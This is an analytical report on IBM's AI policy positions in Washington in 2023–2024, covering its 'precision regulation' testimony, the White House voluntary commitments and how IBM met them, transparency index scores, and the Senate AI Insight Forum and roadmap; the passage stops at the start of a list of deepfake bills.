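# IBM and AI policy in the White House and Congress, 2023–2024

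## What IBM asked Congress for in May 2023

IBM uses the term "precision regulation" for an approach to AI law that regulates particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, rather than the technology itself. IBM argued for this approach in Washington throughout 2023 and 2024, while Congress and the White House were working out how to respond to systems such as ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, presented it to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 16 May 2023. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI.

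IBM sells AI to businesses. A week before the hearing, IBM (2023) announced watsonx, a platform that includes a studio where companies train or adapt AI models, a store for their data, and a governance toolkit that produces documentation and detects bias. The studio offers some models that IBM trains and others from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. IBM had no consumer chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery called IBM "not a consumer-facing company" and described clients who use its AI to run supply chains and protect financial networks from fraud.

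This business gives IBM a stake in whether the law regulates those who build AI models or those who use AI systems. Rules for builders could apply to IBM, while rules for users will often apply to its customers, who have a reason to buy the governance toolkit if they must test for bias and keep records. IBM's stake doesn't make its argument wrong.

### Foundation models and two kinds of rule

For years developers mostly built a separate AI model for each task. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* explains that a foundation model learns from broad data and can then serve as the base for many different systems. Companies can use such a model directly or first tune it with a small amount of specialised data, IBM notes. In its *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, lists fluency with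 human-like text among the advances over earlier models.

A developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. A company that builds a model and runs it in its own product is both.

A use-based rule applies because of what someone does with an AI system, such as deciding on credit or hiring. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as its capability or the computation used to train it, regardless of how it is used. Altman proposed a model-based rule to senators when he suggested requiring licences for models above some amount of training computation or, preferably, above some level of capability, such as being able to help create novel biological agents. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI, IBM urge U.S. senate to act on AI regulation* (2023) likewise contrasted Altman's call for registration and licences for sufficiently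 sophisticated models with Montgomery's call for rules on how people use AI tools rather than on how companies develop them.

### The 2020 paper

IBM had held this position for more than three years. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of its Policy Lab set it out in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which IBM issued on 21 January 2020, the day before its chief executive led a panel on AI at Davos. According to *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020), IBM wanted a consensus on rules stricter than industry alone might produce but looser than governments might impose. Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, told Brody and Carville that if companies refused or waited, governments would be more likely to react to an incident with prescriptive rules.

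Hagemann and Leclerc proposed five duties for companies:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, accountable for internal guidance and compliance.
2. Assess every system's potential for harm, and keep detailed, auditable assessments for high-risk uses.
3. Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses, to a degree that depends on the risk.
4. Be able to explain any determination with significant consequences for a person, which means keeping audit trails for input and training data.
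5. Test for bias before deployment and, where appropriate, afterwards.

IBM divided companies into "providers" and "owners" of AI, roughly equivalent to the later terms "developers" and "deployers", and wanted stricter duties for riskier systems. Risk depended on the intended use, the level of automation and how heavily the user relied on the system. Companies would not have to disclose source code or trade secrets, and they could meet the bias-testing duty through agreed standards and best practices, without new AI-specific requirements.

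### The testimony

Montgomery began the argument in her written statement by comparing AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and the rules for those two products depend mainly on their use. She argued that AI is also "just a tool", so Congress should regulate its deployment in specific cases.

The comparison is a little too convenient, because a foundation model becomes part of the product, unlike a wrench used to build an aeroplane. Marcus told the same hearing that a system's biases depend heavily on its training data. A developer's choices can therefore affect people through every product built on the model. This doesn't defeat the case for use-based rules, but it does mean that the developer supplies more than a neutral tool.

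The proposal had four elements. The first was different rules for different risks, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. The second was clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, so that companies know in advance which requirements they face. Montgomery suggested judging risk partly by the size and likelihood of the potential harm.

That guidance is important, but IBM did not supply a finished list of high-risk uses. Montgomery's statement mentioned credit, housing, employment and law enforcement, and under questioning she added elections and misinformation. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific reforms, she pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which would ban some uses entirely, and said that Congress needed to define the highest-risk ones. A footnote in NAIAC (2023) records "much discussion and disagreement" about which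 uses belong in that category and quotes IBM's contrast between a television recommender and a system that screens job applicants. Montgomery was a member of the committee, so the quotation is weak evidence that IBM had persuaded anyone else.

The third element was transparency. Consumers should know when they are dealing with AI and whether they can reach a real person instead. Developers should have to disclose technical information about a model's development and performance, and the data used to train it. The fourth was a mandatory impact assessment for higher-risk uses. Companies would test their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. Deployers of high-risk systems would then keep monitoring and re-testing them. This proposal was firmer than the one in the 2020 paper, which relied more on standards and incentives for bias testing.

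Montgomery also wrote that companies developing or using AI "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, including a lead ethics official and an ethics board or similar body. When she spoke, she left out the words in parentheses. As an example of such a board's work, she cited IBM's decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products, in which the company's own board was central. The example fits awkwardly with her thesis, because IBM had judged the risk of a general-purpose technology serious enough to stop selling it, rather than selling it for safe uses and refusing it for dangerous ones. However, a company may hold itself to a broader standard than it wants in law.

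Montgomery also rejected a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. An open letter had called for the pause that spring, and Marcus had signed it. Montgomery wrote that no pause was needed because "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". She offered no evidence for this, and Marcus told the senators that even the makers of these systems don't entirely understand how they work. When Senator Josh Hawley pressed her, Montgomery said more modestly that she was "not sure how practical it is to pause". Altman also opposed a fixed pause, and by the end of the hearing Marcus agreed that it was unrealistic.

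She used her sharpest language about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. She wrote that regulating AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application" would be "a serious error" because it would arbitrarily hinder innovation. A risk-based law would still apply if the technology changed unexpectedly, since it would cover the use and whoever caused the harm. This is an advantage over a threshold written around the models of 2023, which would need revising as methods improved, as Altman conceded about his own computation threshold.

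Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main difficulty. The same tool can write a joke or produce election fraud, she said, and she did not see how a law organised around uses would tell the two apart. Her time ran out and Montgomery did not reply. IBM could have answered that the law can punish the fraud whatever tool the fraudster used. But the company offering a general chatbot has not picked one use to assess, and the person typing the request is unlikely to file an impact assessment. (There is also the separate worry that some models are dangerous before anyone has chosen a use, which became central to the October 2023 executive order.)

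### One model, two uses

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that supports decisions on credit. Suppose both run on the same foundation model. A developer trains it, a restaurant guide puts it into a chatbot, and a bank tunes it to score loan applications. If the official guidance lists credit as high-risk, the duties in her written statement fall roughly like this:

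| Duty | Restaurant chatbot | Credit system | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose technical information and training data | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI and whether they can reach a person | Yes | Yes, if applicants interact with it | The guide or the bank, by implication |
| Assess impact, test for bias and attest to it | No | Yes | Not specified beyond "companies" |
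| Monitor and re-test continually | No | Yes | The bank |
| Appoint an ethics official and set up a board | Yes | Yes | All three companies |

IBM's scheme would regulate the restaurant guide lightly because a bad dinner recommendation does little damage, while a biased credit score can deprive someone of a home. Montgomery also told the senators that "AI is not a shield". A company that discriminates in granting credit is already responsible under existing law and could not blame the software.

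If the bank's system scores applications in the background, the applicant never interacts with it, so the notice duty as Montgomery described it may not apply. IBM's 2020 duty to explain consequential decisions would have covered that applicant better. The bank may also be unable to fix a problem that its tests reveal. If they show that the system marks down qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the cause might be the bank's old lending records, which the bank can correct, or the developer's training data, which the bank may never have seen. The bank can stop using the system, but it can't retrain the original model unless the developer gives it the means. IBM's principle is that duties should go to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and if the training data is the cause, that is the developer.

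### The duty that does not depend on use

The disclosure requirement in the first row of the table fits poorly with the rest of IBM's position. Montgomery had urged Congress to make rules for specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself", but this requirement would apply to a model's developer whether the model was used to recommend noodles or score loans. It is far milder than a licence, since it would not stop anyone from building or releasing a model.

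The two are partly compatible. Deployers cannot assess a system they know nothing about, so information from the developer helps them carry out their own duties. IBM's AI FactSheets, which Montgomery compared to nutrition labels, give its clients this information. But she justified the legal duty more broadly, as a way to give "society better visibility into how these models operate". That reason applies even when no deployer plans a high-risk use.

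IBM's emphasis on the duty also varied. Montgomery left it out of her spoken opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing. She raised it during questions, telling Kennedy that companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform, without limiting this to any use. She described a similar requirement to Senator Chris Coons, but for algorithms in the context of elections, which fits precision regulation much better.

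Less than three weeks later the duty was missing again. Senator Richard Durbin had asked in writing which guardrails IBM supported, and Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, replied on 5 June with a list of seven items. The only one on disclosure concerned "consumer-facing uses of AI". This is weak evidence of a retraction, because the list also omits the ethics official, which IBM had supported since 2020. The list may just be a compressed version. Still, Durbin had asked for specifics, and Montgomery included several items that were not in her May statement. IBM backed the duty in May and did not press it in June, but the documents do not establish that it changed its mind.

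### Other hard questions

The new items on the June list dealt mostly with enforcement. IBM wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns, and it wanted regulators with technical expertise to enforce the rules rather than individuals suing under a private right of action. It also asked for a way to find harms that existing regulators lack the power to remedy. Federal preemption takes up only one line, but it could leave people in states with broader protections less protected if Congress passed a narrow law.

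Montgomery's written answer on private lawsuits differs from what she had told the subcommittee. Its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had said that the duty of care she favoured seemed to fit a private right of action, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." She moved straight on to discrimination law, so she may have been agreeing only with the part about care. In her June answers, she also rejected a new liability framework for AI.

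She had also wavered on whether a new AI agency was needed. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed one, but later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a nimble body to monitor AI. The June list leans towards existing regulators but does not quite rule out a new one.

Durbin also asked how to protect children from AI. Montgomery answered that rules should target the companies "actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals", and that a comprehensive federal privacy law would address many of the concerns. Targeting those companies follows from precision regulation, and it also shifts the burden away from IBM, which, she noted in the same answer, has limited exposure to consumer products.

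Blumenthal asked how AI companies should respect and compensate the artists and journalists whose work they use as training data. Sorting AI uses by risk does not help much here, because any harm begins when the developer copies the work, before a deployer has chosen a use. Montgomery said developers should train on lawfully accessed data, and she pointed to content licensing and to robots.txt files, which website owners can use to ask automated programs to stay away. She added that some computational analysis of protected work may be lawful under fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits certain copying without the owner's consent.

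## The White House voluntary commitments IBM signed in September 2023

Four months after Montgomery testified, IBM made voluntary commitments to the White House, several of which concern AI models themselves rather than particular uses of them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same commitments in July 2023. On 12 September, the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

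These voluntary commitments carry no penalty for breaking them. The law firm Proskauer noted in *Busy Week in AI* (2023) that the July pledges had no enforcement mechanism, although the Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that falsely claimed to comply. The White House called the pledges a bridge to government action, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

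### The eight promises

The text that IBM signed is the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The first two commitments come under safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust. Each company promised to:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Independent experts should take part, and the tests should give attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
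2. Work towards sharing information about risks and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and governments, and join a forum that develops common standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, by limiting staff access, storing them securely and running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
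5. Develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools to check whether the company's own system made something.
6. Publish reports on significant new models. These should cover capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, empower trust and safety teams, and protect children.
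8. Support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens learn about the technology.

### Which IBM models the promises covered

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful ..." the signing company's "current most advanced model". This limit covers the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. The other three commitments do not depend on a particular model.

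The clause names no IBM model. It excludes everything IBM already had on the market and any later model no more powerful than IBM's best. A new flagship in IBM's Granite family of language models would fall within the clause if it were more powerful than its predecessor. It's unclear whether "current" refers to the day IBM signed or the day of each release.

The July clause, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), instead used the whole industry's frontier as the benchmark, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4. Under that wording, IBM would have had to build a more capable model than OpenAI's before its model-specific promises applied to anything. The September wording made IBM's signature mean more, because IBM only had to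 improve on its own work for those promises to apply.

Neither clause clearly addresses a company that supplies other developers' models. IBM's watsonx platform already offered models from Hugging Face, and IBM (2026) has since announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy AI across clients' core operations. The clauses are most naturally read as making each signatory responsible for the models it produces, since a company can't protect the weights of a model it has never held. OpenAI's own pledge would then cover OpenAI's models.

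### Signing a pledge and opposing a law

The sixth commitment is the closest to an earlier IBM proposal, Montgomery's disclosure duty for developers. The commitment requires more detail on performance, including adversarial test results, but unlike her proposal it does not mention training data. It also requires companies to describe suitable and unsuitable uses, which would help deployers judge risk in the way IBM wanted.

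Red-teaming, weight protection and watermarking fit less well with rules based on use, because a developer has to do this work before any customer has chosen a use. The scope clause also makes the duty depend on the model's power, which reverses the priorities IBM had recommended to senators. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on an old Granite model, none of the model-specific promises apply, although credit was one of Montgomery's examples of a high-risk use. But if IBM releases a more powerful model, it has promised to red-team it and publish a report, even if the only customer is a restaurant guide.

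Signing did not contradict Montgomery's argument, which was about what the law should require of every company. A pledge binds only the companies that volunteer, and it lets them decide how much testing is enough. A company can believe that red-teaming its best models is good practice and that a law requiring it would be a mistake, so IBM's signature is not evidence that it had come to support model-based law.

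The preamble describes the commitments as designed to advance a legal regime for generative AI and refers to expected regulations on the same issues. A company firmly opposed to any such regulation might have hesitated to sign a document with that language. But IBM could expect a law without supporting it, and the preamble doesn't specify what form the law should take.

Some of the wording the White House added in September is closer to IBM's own. The new preamble recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, much as IBM distinguishes developers from deployers. The red-teaming commitment now qualifies its list of dangers with "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither text identifies who asked for these changes, and seven other companies signed the same version, so the resemblance does not establish that IBM influenced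 the wording.

### What IBM did afterwards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own words, and gave each company a yes or no on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and used each company's flagship model for indicators that concerned a model. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

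IBM met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%, which was also the average for all the companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six companies that scored higher than IBM all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. IBM had the highest score of the eight September signatories, whose average was 44.6%.

| Commitment | What IBM's documents showed | IBM | Average |
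| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | Staff volunteers test models; an outside company tested Granite, but IBM did not describe how | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Membership of the AI Alliance and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium; no regular channel to government about Granite | 2 of 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | Security services for clients; no clear statement that IBM applies them to Granite | 0 of 3 | 23% |
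| Outside reporting of flaws | Nothing relevant | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | Flagship models that produce no audio or images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | A technical report and model card for Granite 3.0, and published restrictions on use | 6 of 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Safety research and open-source privacy tools; nothing on protecting children | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | $30 million in technology and services for water management; a plan to train two million people in AI by 2026 | 2 of 3 | 35% |

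(Wang and colleagues also give the weight-security average as 17%. The difference comes from Palantir, which they score at 0% in one place and 100% in another.)

Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking by default to companies whose flagship models produce only text, so IBM's marks there don't measure its conduct. Without those points, IBM met 12 of 26 indicators, or 46%. Other companies benefited from the same rule, which is therefore a reason to discount IBM's absolute score more than its rank.

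A few of the other judgements could have gone differently. IBM received a point for sharing information with companies because it belongs to the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development. This looks generous, because the researchers required sharing beyond what is already public and did not give Adobe and Inflection the same point for their membership of other industry groups. IBM lost a point for safety evaluations because its Granite 3.0 report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That seems a strict reading, since the White House had asked for evaluations "in areas such as dangerous capabilities", and only as far as companies could responsibly disclose them.

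IBM also received no credit for empowering a trust and safety team. The researchers considered IBM's watsonx governance product, but in their explanation they did not mention the ethics board that Montgomery had described to Congress. The board might not have changed the result, since Microsoft received no credit for its responsible AI council.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Companies may keep quiet about security because describing it could help an attacker, so IBM's zero on weight security is weak evidence about what it does in private. The score also has little bearing on IBM's open releases, because the third commitment protects weights only until the company chooses to publish them. IBM had its own reasons to favour publishing. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in *IBM CEO Welcomes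 US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that open innovation was the best way to address potential safety concerns.

The zero for outside reporting is more informative. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has every reason to say so. (Some companies do run invitation-only schemes.)

Under the first commitment, companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right that companies promised to publish information only under the sixth. If the scope clause covered Granite 3.0, IBM broke that promise by not disclosing how its outside testers worked. IBM did publish red-teaming results, which is why it scored for adversarial testing under the sixth commitment even though it got nothing under the first.

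Scoring from public documents also favours companies that publish a lot. Among the commitments that required IBM to do something, it scored best on public reporting, which the researchers could observe directly. They could not tell whether IBM guarded its model weights or whether the pledge caused any of its work. IBM is not among the eight signatories they name as having published or discussed their own accounts of how they were meeting the commitments.

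### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, the area where IBM has done best, in more detail. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy; the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and its distribution and use. A developer that discloses a lot can score highly even if its model is unsafe or it obtained its data unfairly.

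*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers, each of which submitted a report on its flagship model. It lists IBM fourth and describes its score as near the mean of 58. Nemko Digital's *The Transparency Divergence in AI*, a commercial source, gives IBM's exact score as 64, which is consistent with the index's statement that 11 of the 14 developers scored below 65. IBM was already unusually open about data, as one of only three developers to earn at least six of the ten points in that category. Its submission, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), put Granite's training data at 2.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

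IBM scored 95 for its Granite 3.3 model in the latest edition, from December 2025, while the average fell to about 41. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is the highest score in the index's history and that IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The rise from 64 to 95 does not measure improvement exactly, because the researchers changed the indicators between the two editions. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several indicators harder, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the rise. Effort accounts for some of the gap between companies. IBM wrote its own submission, while the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies, and Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably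 higher when they prepare their own.

IBM's business probably matters too. The top three companies in 2025 all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask what went into a model before they build on it. Some disclosures are also easier for such a company than for a consumer chatbot company that trains on its users' conversations. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point on the use of customer data by stating that it does not train Granite on prompts from watsonx.

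The White House pledge is a less likely cause of IBM's score. The five other signatories in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all fell in a middle group of companies that averaged 36. The index also covers training data, computing power and energy, which the sixth commitment leaves out. In disclosing training data, IBM went beyond its pledge and did what it had asked Congress to require of developers.

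## Arvind Krishna at the Senate AI Insight Forum, and what the Senate did next

On 13 September 2023, the day after the White House announced IBM's commitments, Arvind Krishna attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum. The nine forums were closed-door meetings between senators and invited experts that ran until 6 December. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, hosted them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that Schumer thought the usual committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI.

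### A closed room

Heinrich's office, in *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, counted 22 experts at the first meeting. More than 65 senators attended. They could submit written questions but could not question the speakers directly, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "just plain wrong" for technology billionaires to lobby Congress in private with no questions asked. She also told reporters she did not understand why the hosts had barred the press (Michigan Public, 2023). Senator Josh Hawley objected more to the guests, whom he called "the biggest monopolists in the world" (Fortune, 2023).

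The hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later explained that they wanted experts to challenge one another candidly. That was a reasonable aim, but the format meant that nobody could press Krishna as senators had pressed Montgomery in May. Their questions had drawn more out of her than her prepared statement offered, including two different answers on whether the country needed an AI agency.

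The working group's attendance lists show Krishna at the first forum and no one from IBM at the other eight. IBM was therefore absent when the Senate discussed high-impact uses, liability and transparency, the subjects where IBM's proposals were most specific.

### What Krishna said, and where

Neither Schumer's account of the first forum nor Miller's quotes Krishna. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every person raised a hand, presumably including Krishna. But the question was so broad that both Altman, who wanted licences for powerful models, and Krishna, who did not want them, could agree.

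The participants disagreed about how to regulate AI. Miller reports that some wanted a new agency and others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as NIST, the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. Miller doesn't name who took which side, but Krishna may have argued against a new agency, since IBM had opposed one that summer, according to FedScoop's *Schumer*.

Krishna had spoken publicly about regulation in July, when he appeared beside Schumer at an event in IBM's Manhattan office. Tech Brew's *Chuck Schumer seeks to understand AI before Congress regulates it* (2023) reported that Schumer described his plans for the forums there. Krishna told the audience that governments should leave algorithms alone but "must regulate use cases because those are what drive the benefit and the harm".

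IBM clearly had access to Senator Schumer, who ran the forums, but that does not show that it changed his mind. Schumer's own concerns that day included explainability, or whether an AI system can give a satisfying reason for its decisions. He also worried that companies willing to adopt safeguards would be pressured to drop them if their competitors had none.

Around the time of the forum, Krishna issued a statement with the slogan "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms", which techitcom reproduced. After the forum, where IBM had one of the 22 seats, Montgomery said that everyone should have a seat at the table, "not just a handful of the largest technology companies", according to Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*.

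### The three tenets

The slogan is also the first of three tenets in a commentary that Krishna addressed to Congress and the administration:

1. Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms. The law should regulate high-risk uses most closely, such as those that could bias lending decisions or compromise elections.
2. Make those who create and deploy AI accountable, not immune to liability. The law should consider their different roles and hold each responsible in the context in which it builds or uses AI.
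3. Support open AI innovation, not a licensing regime. Nobody should need a licence to develop AI, and the government should help by funding the National AI Research Resource, a proposed shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

IBM made the same case abroad. *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, published in the Philippines by Inquirer Business on 10 October 2023, contains the same tenets without the references to US law and research funding.

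Krishna supported the first tenet by arguing that the law should treat AI as it treats semiconductors. The United States has never licensed the invention of new chips, he wrote, but regulates when, where and how people use them. For example, an engineer can design a faster processor without permission, but a company that builds it into a medical device has to satisfy the rules for medical devices.

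The chip analogy works better than Montgomery's wrench because a chip, like a foundation model, is a general component used in many different products. But chip policy also depends on more than use. The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips according to their performance, partly because it has little control over what a foreign buyer later does with them. Krishna's claim about licensing still holds, since these controls limit where a chip can go and not who may invent it. However, they regulate a property of the technology, which his first tenet rejects.

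### The dispute over licensing

At the May hearing, Altman proposed a new agency to issue licences, which it could revoke if a developer did not meet its safety standards. Microsoft also supported licences. Politico's October 2023 interview with Krishna, *IBM CEO*, describes his opposition to licences as a break with competitors such as Microsoft.

The case for a licence is that it works before any harm occurs. A regulator can demand tests, refuse permission or stop a release. A rule about use applies only once someone deploys the system, and a lawsuit usually comes after someone is hurt. This timing matters most when one misuse could kill many people, since no court award would undo a pandemic and the developer probably could not pay it. Criminals will also ignore rules about use, but a licence applies to the developer, who is easier to find.

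Krishna argued that licensing would raise costs, slow innovation and put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, which would "cement the market power of a few players". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their regulator's rules for their own benefit. Some of the companies calling for licensing were among those best able to obtain a licence.

The strength of this argument depends on the threshold. If Congress required licences only for models more capable than GPT-4, a start-up that tuned a small model would not need one, and the burden would fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals. But computation gets cheaper, so a fixed computation threshold would eventually apply to much smaller developers. A licence that required developers to control who uses a model would also be a problem for open-source developers, who can't do so once they have published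 it.

IBM also had a commercial interest here, since its watsonx platform offers open-source models from other developers. The platform would have less to offer if fewer developers could publish their models.

Participants discussed regulatory capture at the eighth forum, which dealt with catastrophic risks. Attendees told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the theory that companies such as OpenAI were using regulation to keep out competitors. This is weak evidence against Krishna's argument, because a licence can entrench large companies even if its proponents are sincere, and no one from IBM was there to say so.

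Krishna was also calmer about the risk of AI taking over from humanity. In October 2023 he said this would not happen "for the next few decades", according to *Tech CEOs differ on AI* (Gordon and Murray, 2023). But he took misuse seriously, and in a Sunday Times interview that month, which IBM republished, he called the use of AI for terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks "a good topic to worry about".

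His case against licensing is weakest on misuse of that kind, because a terrorist will not obey a rule about use, and suing the developer after an attack would come too late.

### The argument for liability

Krishna wanted companies to be held legally responsible for harm rather than required to get permission in advance. He told Politico that when companies are liable for what they create, "it tends to create a lot more accountability". He argued that developers should answer for flaws in their systems that lead to real-world harm, and deployers for the harm they cause by using them. In his commentary, he added that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the damage.

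Krishna opposed giving AI a legal shield like Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects social media companies and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. He called it "a cautionary tale". IBM had criticised the law before. In 2019 Ryan Hagemann, who co-wrote IBM's 2020 paper on precision regulation, argued that companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care when they moderate content (Carrier Management, 2019).

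Krishna acknowledged that liability would expose IBM to legal risk, but less than some of its rivals. IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law, while a much wider range of people can use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. The position therefore suits IBM, but a liability rule should expose some developers more than others, because those that take on more risk ought to pay more when things go wrong.

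IBM had already accepted some of this risk by contract. In late September 2023 it promised legal protection to business customers accused of unintentionally infringing copyright with its generative AI. Microsoft had made a similar offer earlier.

It is less clear what new law Krishna wanted, and he did not tell Politico how Congress should enforce accountability. In June, Montgomery had written that existing common law, which judges develop case by case, could settle most questions of liability. She had also opposed extending Section 230 to AI and preferred enforcement by agencies. IBM's position was therefore no immunity, no new liability framework and no new private right to sue. A rejected job applicant could still rely on discrimination law, but someone whose complaint existing law does not recognise would depend on an agency to take it up.

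In a later interview, reported in Jacobino's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, Krishna said he wanted to make developers "accountable for what the models can do". That sounds closer to a rule about capability than a rule about use, although in the same answer he urged regulators not to regulate the technology.

### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts published a policy roadmap in May 2024. It lists matters for Senate committees to take up, often without specifying what a law should contain. The table compares its recommendations with Krishna's tenets and some of Montgomery's more specific requests.

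| What IBM wanted | What the senators recommended | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter rules for high-risk uses | Find gaps in existing law and, if necessary, add case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, such as testing and explainability | Close |
| No regulation of the technology itself | Consider a risk regime that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems | Conflict |
| Liability for creators and deployers, with no immunity | Consider whether developers, deployers and end users need new or clearer liability standards | Partial, with no position on immunity |
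| No licensing | Work out when the law should require evaluation of a model before deployment | Partial, with no proposal for a licence |
| Support for open innovation | Investigate the implications of open and closed releases | Undecided |
| Money for the National AI Research Resource | Authorise it through the CREATE AI Act, and fund it | Close |
| Disclosure about models and training data | Consider transparency rules for the public, and whether training data needs its own | Partial |
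| A federal privacy law | Support a strong, comprehensive one | Close |

The conflict in the second row matters most. The senators noted that experts had proposed sorting AI by risk in several ways, including by amount of computation, number of model parameters and use case. They then asked committees to consider a regime based on capabilities. Where tests could not measure capabilities directly, committees could look for proxies in the meantime, and those might include computation thresholds.

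The senators also kept use-based rules, in effect favoring different kinds of rule for different dangers. In areas such as credit, housing and health care, they started from existing law and looked for gaps, much as IBM had suggested. They also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring and to review whether other uses should be banned or tightly limited.

The close matches are poor evidence of IBM's influence. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, and several of these ideas had wide support. Heinrich had introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, two months before Krishna attended the forum.

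### The bills IBM backed

IBM publicly backed at least four AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and Congress passed none of them before its session ended in January 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and colleagues, was the broadest of the four bills. It was also the closest to precision regulation, since it aimed to bring more transparency and accountability to the highest-impact applications of AI. Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman, called it a "thoughtful and practical proposal" in a set of endorsements from Thune's office, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). The U.S. Congress record for the *Artificial Intelligence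 Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) shows that the committee did not report its amended text to the full Senate until 18 December. The bill expired about two weeks later.

The other three each dealt with a kind of deepfake, a realistic but fake image, video or recording of a person:

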